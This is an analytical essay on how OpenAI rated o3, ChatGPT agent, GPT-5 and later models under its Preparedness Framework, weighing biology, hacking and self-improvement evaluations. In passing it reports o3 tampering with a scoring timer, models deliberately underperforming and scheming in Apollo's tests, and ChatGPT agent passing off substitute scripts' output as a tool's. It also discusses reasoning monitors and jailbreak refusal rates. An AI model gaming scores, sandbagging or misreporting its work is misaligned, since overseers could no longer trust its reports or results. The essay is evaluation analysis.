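This is the weakest of the three verdicts. In the card's biology section, OpenAI lists the scores and warns that High is near, but never says which result kept the models below it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) makes a similar criticism of AI companies in general, which usually don't explain why their test results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

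OpenAI took precautions that the below-High rating did not require. The released models refused every operational planning step in the long written questions. OpenAI also added a monitor, a reasoning model that can block answers about biological and chemical threats. Red teamers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological answers and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of them. The simulation did not include attackers who change tactics after being blocked, and OpenAI relies on human monitoring for those. Because neither model was rated High, OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it would argue that such protections are enough.

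### The missing indicative thresholds

The text of the card gives no indicative threshold for any test. OpenAI writes that it compared the hacking scores with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework", but the framework contains no scores.

For biology, this means a reader can't tell from the published scores and verdict what kind of decision the Safety Advisory Group made. If the indicative threshold on ProtocolQA was the median scientist's 42%, o3 reached it, and the group must have had some reason to discount the result or give more weight to other evidence. If the threshold was the consensus score of 54%, o3 missed it and the verdict needed no special explanation. Someone who disagreed with the verdict would be disputing the group's judgment in the first case and where OpenAI had set the threshold in the second.

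A reader also can't check whether OpenAI chose the thresholds before it saw the results. It tested the models throughout their training, so many of the scores must be older than the published framework. OpenAI may well have settled the thresholds internally months before publication, but it doesn't say when it did so.

In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its "reasoning for the deployment decision", but not the thresholds.

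### Cybersecurity: success on isolated tasks

In cybersecurity, OpenAI does give reasons. Neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at professional hacking challenges, and neither could attack a simulated network without being given part of the solution. The first reason is difficult to assess, because both models did well on the challenges and OpenAI does not say what would have been sufficient. These are the scores with browsing off and 12 attempts at each challenge:

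| Challenge level | Deep research | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 89% | 80% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 68% | 55% |
| Professional | 47% | 59% | 41% |

In December 2024, o1 solved only 13% of the professional challenges. By April, o3 was solving well over half. OpenAI attributes the improvement to o3 making better use of tools and long working sessions. OpenAI could rely on o1's failure at student exercises, but if these challenges were the only evidence, it could not do the same for o3.

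### Cybersecurity: failure on simulated networks

The rating depends mostly on the second reason. OpenAI had since built the cyber range it was still planning when it rated deep research. The range used two scenarios.

The first imitates the network of a small online shop. The model starts with control of one machine and has to reach sensitive data stored in the cloud. It must find an administrator's password on an unprotected server, log into the shop's website, exploit a known type of flaw to run its own commands there, and take the credentials for the cloud storage. None of these steps is new, and OpenAI thought a model should have some success with each in isolation. The exercise is difficult because the model has to find the weaknesses and work out the right order for itself.

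The second scenario has only two machines. The model has to find a password that someone left in a readable file, use it to enter the second machine, and exploit a flaw in a program there to gain full control. OpenAI designed this scenario to be easier and describes it as closer to a hacking challenge than to a realistic network.

OpenAI ran each scenario with three amounts of help. Some runs gave the model only the goal and a way in, others added a rough plan, and others supplied partial code for the solution. No model completed either scenario with the goal alone or with the plan. With the code, o3 and o4-mini usually succeeded at both. OpenAI concludes from this that neither model poses "a high autonomous operations risk". Its argument is roughly:

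1. A model able to automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets could break into a small network with known weaknesses.
2. o3 and o4-mini could not, even with a plan.

This is a good inability argument because the networks were not hardened, which makes the test much easier than the ability it is meant to measure.

OpenAI ran the shop scenario only 30 times at each level of help, and 30 failures don't rule out a true success rate of nearly 10%. At that rate, an attacker with 12 attempts would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate is probably lower, because the models also failed when they had a plan to follow.

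Both models also came close to succeeding in places. When given a plan, they made much more progress in the shop scenario but got stuck trying to run their own commands on the web server. In the small scenario, o4-mini reached every intermediate milestone without help and failed only at the final exploit. A human attacker who could supply one missing step might have got considerable use out of either model.

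OpenAI doesn't state the models' token budget, but later tests by UK AISI suggest that it could matter. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its own simulated networks and found that performance kept rising with the budget, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens. Even so, the best single run completed only 22 of 32 steps on a simulated corporate network, so extra tokens alone would probably not have let o3 complete a whole operation there.

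### The other route to High in cybersecurity

A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations, even if it can't manage a whole intrusion. The simulated networks provide little evidence of this ability because the shop scenario used a flaw that was already documented. The hacking challenges are more relevant, and o3 got its best results on them. OpenAI's case for a rating below High here depends on the word "sufficiently," which it doesn't define, and on its earlier point that such challenges are simpler than real targets.

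Pattern Labs, an outside company since renamed Irregular, supplied some of the missing evidence. It gave the models 36 challenges covering evasion of security controls, attacks on simulated networks, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Each model solved 23. In the vulnerability category, o3 succeeded in 29% of attempts on average and o4-mini in 34%. Neither solved any of the four hardest challenges, though a model that could solve half of all challenges at that level would still fail all four about 6% of the time.

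Irregular reports that the models behaved unevenly. When they had a target's source code, they sometimes built their own copy of the target to practise on. At other times they found information they needed to get further in and then ignored it.

OpenAI and Irregular word the conclusion differently. In OpenAI's summary, o3 would give "only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator", while Irregular writes that o3 and o4-mini "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool". OpenAI's claim is about how much the model helps a person, but neither company reports measuring this by having people work with it. Irregular's claim is broader and depends on what counts as significant. Both support a rating below High, and Irregular's tests make that rating more credible than OpenAI's challenge scores do alone.

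### AI self-improvement: the first use of the new threshold

A model meets the new threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, but OpenAI tested how well the models did coding and research tasks on their own.

| Test | Task | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview coding | 18 problems from OpenAI's hiring interviews | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
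| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software faults | 71% (helpful-only) | Better than earlier models |
| OpenAI pull requests | Reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff | 44% | 39% |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 AI research papers from scratch | 18% | 24% |

It also used SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance software jobs worth $500,800 in total. o4-mini earned $56,375 on jobs that involved writing code, but at most $14,250 on jobs that involved choosing the best of several proposed solutions, often because it had misidentified the cause of a fault.

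OpenAI argues that the models can do well-specified coding but perform "poorly" on realistic or open-ended work. It notes that its interview questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes between a month and more than a year. The evidence supports OpenAI's verdict well, although "poorly" is a harsh description of reproducing 44% of the code changes made by its own staff. Hidden tests and written instructions made those changes far better specified than research usually is, and an engineer who failed at more than half of them would not count as strong. On PaperBench, which is closer to research, both models scored below 25%.

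It is much less clear how far the models were from High, because OpenAI gives no human score for any of these tests. Oddly, o1 scored 23% on PaperBench, above the newer o3 and only a point below o4-mini, even though both new models were better at fixing software. Either the new models had made almost no progress at replicating research, or the score depends heavily on something other than research skill, such as the tools OpenAI gave them.

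The larger gap is between how well a model works alone and how much it helps a researcher. An assistant that fails at half its tasks can save a lot of time or waste some, depending on how easy its mistakes are to spot. OpenAI could measure this directly by having some of the researchers named in the threshold, whom it employs, work with the model and others work without it. This would involve none of the danger of a weapons trial, but OpenAI reports no such study for o3.

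METR's results agree with OpenAI's. METR estimated that, with a 50% success rate, o3 could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and o4-mini could complete tasks that take about an hour and a quarter. Those times are longer than for any other public model and longer than METR had projected, but they are still a tiny fraction of a month-long research project.

METR's tests may overstate what the models could do in a real research team. A commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* who works with METR's code reported a growing gap between the models' skill at well-defined tasks and their usefulness in that everyday work. o3 also did worse than some other models on METR's AI research tasks. However, *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* includes a warning not to read much into this, because there were only five such tasks, compared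 with almost 200 in the broader set.

Other limits could make METR's estimate too low. METR had little time and used only simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and it expected more effort to produce higher scores. It did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it wrote that testing before release is not enough by itself to manage risk.

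### Cheating and deliberate failure

METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, the model was supposed to speed up a piece of code, but in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so that the code appeared to take almost no time. METR counted successful cheating as failure, so the cheating did not inflate the time estimates.

Cheating to raise a score does not weaken a below-High rating, but a model that can manipulate its score might also lower it. Apollo Research found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes underperformed on purpose when given a goal that underperforming would serve. o3 did so in some runs even when its instructions contained no goal.

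There is no evidence that o3 deliberately underperformed on the biology or hacking tests. METR noticed no deliberate underperformance, though it cautioned that the model's outputs would not necessarily reveal it. In Apollo's tests, which were designed to provoke deception, o3 and o4-mini both schemed less than o1. Apollo considered catastrophic harm from scheming unlikely. It also ran separate sabotage tests, in which it told the models to damage other AI systems. The evidence from these was incomplete because some tests were run only once and some produced no result for o3.

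Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI should address this problem by either using methods that overcome deliberate underperformance or assuming that the model's true score is higher than measured. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it did either before rating o3 and o4-mini.

METR thought that reliably detecting deliberate failure would probably require analysing a model's internal reasoning. In April 2026, OpenAI added tests to its online version of the card that measure how well a second model can detect safety-relevant behaviour by reading o3's reasoning. o3 did as well as o1 or better. It was also very bad at changing its reasoning on request, succeeding only about 1% of the time when the reasoning was long. These results suggest that someone reading o3's reasoning would have had a fair chance of noticing deliberate failure, but OpenAI does not report having checked the reasoning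 behind the 2025 capability scores.

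## ChatGPT agent: treated as High without proof of the capability

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with the browser agent Operator and can run code in a terminal. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, the threshold for High, but that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

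OpenAI left open whether ChatGPT agent had the capability and applied the safeguards for High capability anyway. Version 2 of the framework has no name for this kind of verdict. It lists three things the Safety Advisory Group can do with test results: find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The list leaves room for other steps, such as this one.

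### The biology results

OpenAI gave the agent the same four written tests it had used for o3. It shows most of the agent's scores only in charts, but describes how they compare.

| Test | ChatGPT agent and earlier models | ChatGPT agent and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages of making a weapon | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing | No human score |
| Virology troubleshooting | No higher than earlier models | Above the 40% average |
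| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Highest of the models compared | Below the 42% median expert and the 54% consensus |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not described | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the consensus (80%) |

In April, OpenAI published a ProtocolQA score of 43% for helpful-only o3 with browsing, one point above the median scientist. In July, when it reported the agent's result, it lowered o3's score after "further decontamination efforts", and every model was then below the median. The correction makes April's decision to rate o3 below High look better than it did at the time. But the agent was rated High with a lower score than the one OpenAI had published for o3 when it rated o3 below High.

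Eight members of SecureBio, an outside organisation that studies biological risks, tested a helpful-only version of the agent. They thought it was about as good as o3 on most tasks but better on those that require finding and combining several sources, an ability they considered particularly useful to a malicious user. SecureBio picked ten very difficult questions that depend on a thorough search of the scientific literature and that o3 usually gets wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right only about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, though SecureBio had chosen questions that favour a model good at searching. The agent failed on 15 hard virology questions, as o3 had.

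A product change undermined two of SecureBio's other tests, on human pathogens and molecular biology. During these tests, the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. It scored below o3, but those scores are poor evidence of what it could do at full effort. The agent also had mixed results on tasks that required action. It designed DNA fragments almost perfectly, but when it could not install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

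OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its knowledge as close to a specialist's and expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most. They thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work. But they warned that the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice. Signature Science, the contractor that had tested o1, again found that the model gave no significant help with designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.

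OpenAI did test novices, but only with written quizzes and with the safeguards switched on. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took hour-long quizzes on making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They could use only search engines for one quiz, and both search engines and the agent for another. Average scores on anthrax were 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. On abrin, they were 44.7% without it and 50.5% with it. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but OpenAI had not designed the study to detect a moderate one. Low scores could also mean that the model's refusals had worked. OpenAI therefore used the study as evidence for its safeguards, not to rate the capability.

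### What changed after o3

Between April and July, the burden of proof changed more than the evidence did. OpenAI had rated o3 below High after it beat some of the human scores and missed others. The agent did no better against the same human scores, so a reader who had only the written tests could not have told which model was rated High. The new evidence came from people who watched the agent search and combine sources, and OpenAI described the improvement as "incremental".

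OpenAI mainly argued that its models were already on the cusp of High, and that several recent improvements could together carry a model across the threshold even if each looked minor. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before it, but it doesn't establish that the threshold lies between o3 and ChatGPT agent. The same reasoning would have applied to o3, since OpenAI had already given the "on the cusp" warning with deep research in February.

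OpenAI may have applied the High label when it did because its safeguards were ready. By July, it had written the internal Safeguards Report and had the protections that a High model needs before release, including a two-stage monitor that checked all of the agent's traffic. The label would therefore no longer delay the launch. OpenAI does not give this as a reason, and the agent's new ability to act on its own may have mattered more.

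In cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, OpenAI still required proof of the capability before rating the agent High. The agent performed about as well as o3 and o4-mini on a new, harder set of hacking challenges, and it could not break into either simulated network without being given part of the solution. It was no better than earlier models at software engineering and AI research tasks. OpenAI rated it below High in both categories, although it had rated the agent High in biology on results that were also close to o3's. The different treatment is defensible in cybersecurity, where the agent failed on the same easy networks as o3. But OpenAI's case is largely that the agent resembles o3, so any weakness in the case for o3's ratings also applies to the agent's.

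### A decision under uncertainty

When a model's score is too high to support an inability argument, the model may or may not be dangerous. The developer still has to decide whether to apply safeguards, based on the consequences of each possible mistake.

A simple rule is to apply safeguards when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model has the capability, H is the harm the safeguards would be expected to avert if it does, and C is what they cost. Dividing by H gives the lowest probability that justifies them, C/H.

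Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards cost $20 million, counting staff, computing and legitimate users turned away. If the model has the capability, releasing it without safeguards creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. The safeguards would prevent 80% of that loss, so H is $800 million and the break-even probability is 20/800, or 2.5%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability should apply the safeguards, since their expected benefit is $80 million. This is consistent with that person's belief that the model probably lacks the capability.

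The rule can require safeguards even for a model judged to be below High. In the earlier invented example of an inability argument, a low score on a fairly good test still left an 8% chance that the model was capable. That is above the break-even point of 2.5%, so the model would need safeguards despite its low score. More expensive precautions need stronger evidence. A halt to development that cost $400 million and averted the same harm would make sense only if the probability that the model was capable were above 50%.

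OpenAI publishes no estimate of p, H or C, and does not claim to have reasoned this way. Some of the safeguards' drawbacks are visible, though. When OpenAI tested its biology monitor on difficult examples, about 35% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Such errors would block real users' research, and OpenAI planned a trusted access programme to give vetted life scientists a less restricted version.

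### The case for precaution, and the objections

Proof that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon could come only from a dangerous experiment or a real attack. A precautionary High rating lets a company act before either happens. It also lets the company practice using its safeguards before lives depend on them. And if a company will apply safeguards whatever the model scores, it has little to gain from using weak tests.

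OpenAI also has less reason to find out whether the model met the threshold. Once the safeguards are running, a convincing laboratory study might change only the wording of the system card, so the public may never learn the answer.

OpenAI carried the High label over to later models. In August 2025, it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 series, as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and again wrote that it lacked definitive evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explained a new coding model's High label in biology by saying that OpenAI had done the same for other GPT-5 models. Without browsing, that model still scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Carrying the label over is a sensible default while models keep improving, but if the original precaution was mistaken, it would also preserve that mistake and its drawbacks.

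The distinction between "treated as High" and "High" is also easy to miss. Fortune covered the agent's launch under the headline *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025), although OpenAI had said it did not know whether the agent had that ability.

It is also unclear whether a precautionary High rating carries all the requirements of one based on demonstrated capability. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the agent's system card, says it would have been better for OpenAI to state whether it claimed to have the security controls that version 2 requires at High. It also reports finding nothing in the card about misalignment. The framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model can carry out long sequences of harmful actions by itself and "has" High capabilities in any tracked category. OpenAI could argue that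 this rule does not apply to a model it merely treats as High.

### The laboratory trial of 2026

The 153-participant trial that Active Site described is the most direct evidence on what novices could do with AI models of the agent's generation. Hong and colleagues, who published the results in February 2026, randomly assigned novices to work in a laboratory with mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

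Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better, and a six-point gain would nearly double the completion rate.

The result makes it less likely that ChatGPT agent met the High threshold. A model that could reliably coach beginners through laboratory work should have produced far more than four successes. The result also supports OpenAI's earlier, unsourced argument for o1 that written knowledge does not replace hands-on skill. But the threshold sets no minimum share of novices, so even a small increase might count. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, and the experts who tested the agent were most worried about novices who persist.

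OpenAI could not have used these results in July 2025, so they do not show that its precaution was unreasonable. Under the invented numbers above, someone who lowered their estimate from 10% to 3% after reading the trial would still apply the safeguards, though 3% is barely high enough to justify them. The trial is a better argument for reassessing the need for safeguards with each new model than for removing them from all models.

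### GPT-5.3-Codex: the precaution spreads to cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) announced that the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November. OpenAI had rated that model below High but expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

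The December post also described High differently from version 2 of the framework. One of the post's two conditions was that a model could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, whereas the framework refers to removing bottlenecks and automating operations. A model could meet the post's looser condition by helping a skilled person.

Although OpenAI was planning for High, it rated the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High as well. It first applied the High label in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had the capability, but could not rule it out.

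This time OpenAI explained the rule it had followed. It studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a benchmark and a passing score for each skill. Passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all.

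For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had relied on a general judgement about accumulated progress. The February rule is clearer, and outsiders can dispute specific parts of it. OpenAI also listed reasons why a passing score might overstate the danger, such as that its simulated networks had no active defenders.

A higher label does not necessarily mean a much more capable model. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. It scored 87%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. The two models also performed equally well on professional hacking challenges. Any fixed cut-off will separate some nearly identical models, and OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of caution.

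OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in the system card.

### Astra: from doubt to a finding

Six months later, OpenAI faced the same doubt about the next level, Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

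On 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws before, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. It then combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full administrative access.

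OpenAI had no evidence of this kind for ChatGPT agent. One real success can establish an ability that no number of question sets would prove. Applying the threshold still took some judgement, because it covers flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and the published examples involve only a few systems. OpenAI also does not say how much the experts guided the model. Even so, the examples are much stronger evidence than a failure to rule the capability out.

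OpenAI settled the cybersecurity question in 25 days, but the question about ChatGPT agent and biology is still open. Testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine and see whether it succeeds, but they can't let a novice try to make a biological weapon. A precautionary rating can therefore be brief in cybersecurity, but in biology it may last indefinitely unless researchers run more trials with safe substitutes.

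### Whether OpenAI had to halt development

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, although version 2 requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, it paused the internal activities that did not meet its new security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still paused but that some training and evaluations met the new requirements.

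OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July. Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI says that these delays gave it time to build and test the safeguards Astra needed, and that they now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The safeguards include isolated test environments, restrictions on network access, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In a test of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

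Whether OpenAI followed its own instruction depends on how the instruction is read. If only a finding of Critical triggers the duty to halt, that duty began around 1 September, when OpenAI considered the safeguards ready. If serious doubt is enough, as it was for High in biology, the duty began on 7 August, and the work that continued was permissible only if the controls announced that day already amounted to a Critical standard. The second reading does not automatically put OpenAI in breach, because the framework requires it to have "specified" the safeguards, not to have them all in place.

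However, Version 2 left the Critical standard to be written later, and on 18 August OpenAI still described the framework update as future work. On 1 September it said the safeguards must prevent attackers from using Astra to break into hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI has not published what level of performance would meet these aims. Outsiders can see that Astra's model-level refusals failed in 8.5% of the jailbreak tests, but they can't tell how many failures a Critical standard would allow once the other protections are included.

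OpenAI released the model in early September. Its *Safety overview* calls the model the most capable the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reported that Altman favored a general release because he did not think keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was a good strategy.

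## GPT-5: below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a family of models with a router that picks one for each request. It treated the family's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution. It rated GPT-5 below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so it still relied on inability arguments in those two categories, three weeks after it had stopped relying on one for biology.

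### GPT-5's results on the hacking tests

GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges. In April, o3 had solved 59% of the professional-level challenges, but in July OpenAI replaced the set with more recent challenges and removed the trivial ones, so GPT-5's lower score doesn't mean it is worse at hacking than o3.

In August, OpenAI also expanded its simulated networks from two scenarios to five. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published in November for a coding model descended from GPT-5, gives results for each scenario. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

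| Scenario | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to another machine with valid accounts and gain higher privileges | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Find a permitted communication channel out of a newly captured machine | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Exploit a web application, steal credentials and change access rules | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Break into an online shop's network and collect its data | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

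The fifth scenario produced no result for any of the four models, and OpenAI later fixed it.

Sixteen failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%. GPT-5 failed all 64 attempts across the four networks, which puts its average rate below about 5%. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex may be partly luck, because a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing a given scenario, which takes only one success in 16 attempts.

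Irregular, the outside company that had tested o3, gave GPT-5 challenges of the same three kinds. GPT-5 solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 11 of the 17 medium ones and 1 of the 6 hard ones. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes GPT-5 as able to plan and carry out clever attacks, but not reliably. It sometimes identified the right approach but didn't follow it, either because it concluded the approach wouldn't work or because it tried a simpler idea that failed.

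### The argument for the cybersecurity verdict

As with o3, the argument has to rule out both routes to High, automating whole operations and automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. It needs five premises:

1. A model that could automate whole operations would get through a small simulated network at least once in 16 attempts.
2. GPT-5 got through none of the four.
3. A model that could automate the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities would solve most expert-level challenges.
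4. GPT-5 solved one in six.
5. Better tools or more working time would not have changed these results much.

The first two premises make a good case, as they did for o3, because these networks have no active defenders and fewer distractions than real ones.

The case against the second route to High is weaker. With only six hard challenges, one success is compatible with a true solving rate anywhere from below 1% to 64%. A dangerous model also might not need to solve most of them, because an attacker with one good exploit for widely used software could do a lot of damage. The 27% result on capture-the-flag challenges strengthens the case, though OpenAI says that such challenges test isolated skills along paths their designers planned.

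### How the reason for the verdict changed

By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed all four networks and scored 76% on the capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI attributes much of the improvement to compaction, which lets the model keep working after it fills its context window. Hacking commands produce long logs, which often filled the window before earlier models finished. GPT-5 wasn't trained in compaction, so these results don't prove that OpenAI underestimated it, but they suggest that it failed partly because it couldn't keep track of a long task, a weakness that better software around a model might also reduce.

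Unlike OpenAI's own tests, Irregular's outside tests showed no progress. Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so. The model solved nine medium challenges but none of the hard ones. Irregular had not made full use of compaction in the time it had, so the set-up may explain much of the disagreement.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. It could no longer argue that its models failed at complete operations, so it relied on CVE-Bench, the consistency test it later used for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's experts considered the web-application flaws in that test fairly straightforward. The model got a general description of its task but not the application's source code, and OpenAI measured how often it succeeded on a single attempt. The model did better than earlier ones but missed the required level, which OpenAI did not publish.

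This argument differs from the one for GPT-5, because GPT-5 lacked the capability, whereas GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had it but made mistakes. Mistakes matter in a live intrusion, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders or lock the attacker out. They matter much less to someone looking for flaws in a copy of the software on a private machine, who can discard the failures. When Irregular tested GPT-5.2, the next general model, the average cost per success was between about $4 and $13 depending on the type of challenge, including failed runs on the solved challenges. At those prices, an attacker working offline can afford an unreliable model. OpenAI's consistency requirement therefore fits the first route to High, which involves live intrusions, better than the second, which involves finding flaws in software.

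OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (11 December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, uses firmer language. It states that the GPT-5.2 models, "like their predecessor models", had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in cybersecurity or self-improvement. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence on cybersecurity. In the same card, OpenAI called its results a lower bound on what the models could do and placed GPT-5.2 at about the level of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that had led OpenAI to expect a High model soon. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and could not rule out that it had reached High.

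Irregular's general results also suggest that GPT-5 came just before a rapid change. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models solved almost none of Irregular's hard tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. It attributes the gains to better reasoning, better training data, and improved tools and supporting software. The August rating still seems right to me for GPT-5, but it was a poor guide to the next model.

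### What the self-improvement tests measure

A model rates High in AI self-improvement if it would help OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. But OpenAI's published tests for GPT-5, like those for o3, give the model research work to do alone.

| Test | Task | Best OpenAI model by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pull requests | Reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff | GPT-5.2 |
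| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Find the causes of 20 real problems that delayed OpenAI projects | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with 8% |
| MLE-bench | Win at least a bronze medal in machine-learning competitions | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2, about level |
| PaperBench | Replicate AI research papers from scratch | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one point ahead of GPT-5.2 |

GPT-5 scored below the best model on each test. OpenAI reported only "modest improvement" from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and still rated Codex-Max below High. If that rating was correct, so was GPT-5's, by a wider margin. But both ratings rely on the same tests and unpublished cut-offs, so the Codex-Max rating doesn't independently confirm GPT-5's.

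How much a failure tells us depends on whether a good engineer would pass.

The pull request test is the fairest comparison with a human engineer. OpenAI restores its code to the state before an employee's change, gives the model written instructions, and runs hidden tests on the result. A strong engineer could presumably make most of these changes, because an employee already did. Failing many of them is therefore evidence against a High rating, but a high score would be weaker evidence for one, because the model doesn't have to decide what needs changing.

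OpenAI-Proof Q&A is much harder. Each of its problems held up a major project by at least a day and took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. Examples include an unexplained drop in performance and a subtle bug in training. The model gets the code and the records of the affected runs and has to explain what went wrong. The best score was 8%, or fewer than two problems out of 20. A single mid-career engineer might also fail most of these problems on the first attempt. OpenAI gives no individual human score, so a reader can't tell how much of the model's failure comes from the difficulty of the test.

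MLE-bench has a similar but milder fault. In each competition, the model gets a graphics processor, a dataset and 24 hours to build a solution. Winning a medal requires a good result against human competitors, and many competent engineers never win one. But each competition has a clear goal and an automatic score, and a researcher's assistant usually has neither. OpenAI reports results for 30 of the 75 competitions, chosen for interest and variety from those with smaller datasets and shorter running times.

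For PaperBench, OpenAI used ten of the original 20 papers, again leaving out those with large data files. The model has to understand a paper's contribution, write the code and run the experiments, all without browsing the web. The full benchmark divides the work into 8,316 separately graded pieces, so a model can earn partial credit without reproducing any paper's main result. This test most resembles a long research project of the four, and poor performance on it is good evidence against a High rating. However, OpenAI again reports no engineer's score for comparison.

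### From working alone to assisting a researcher

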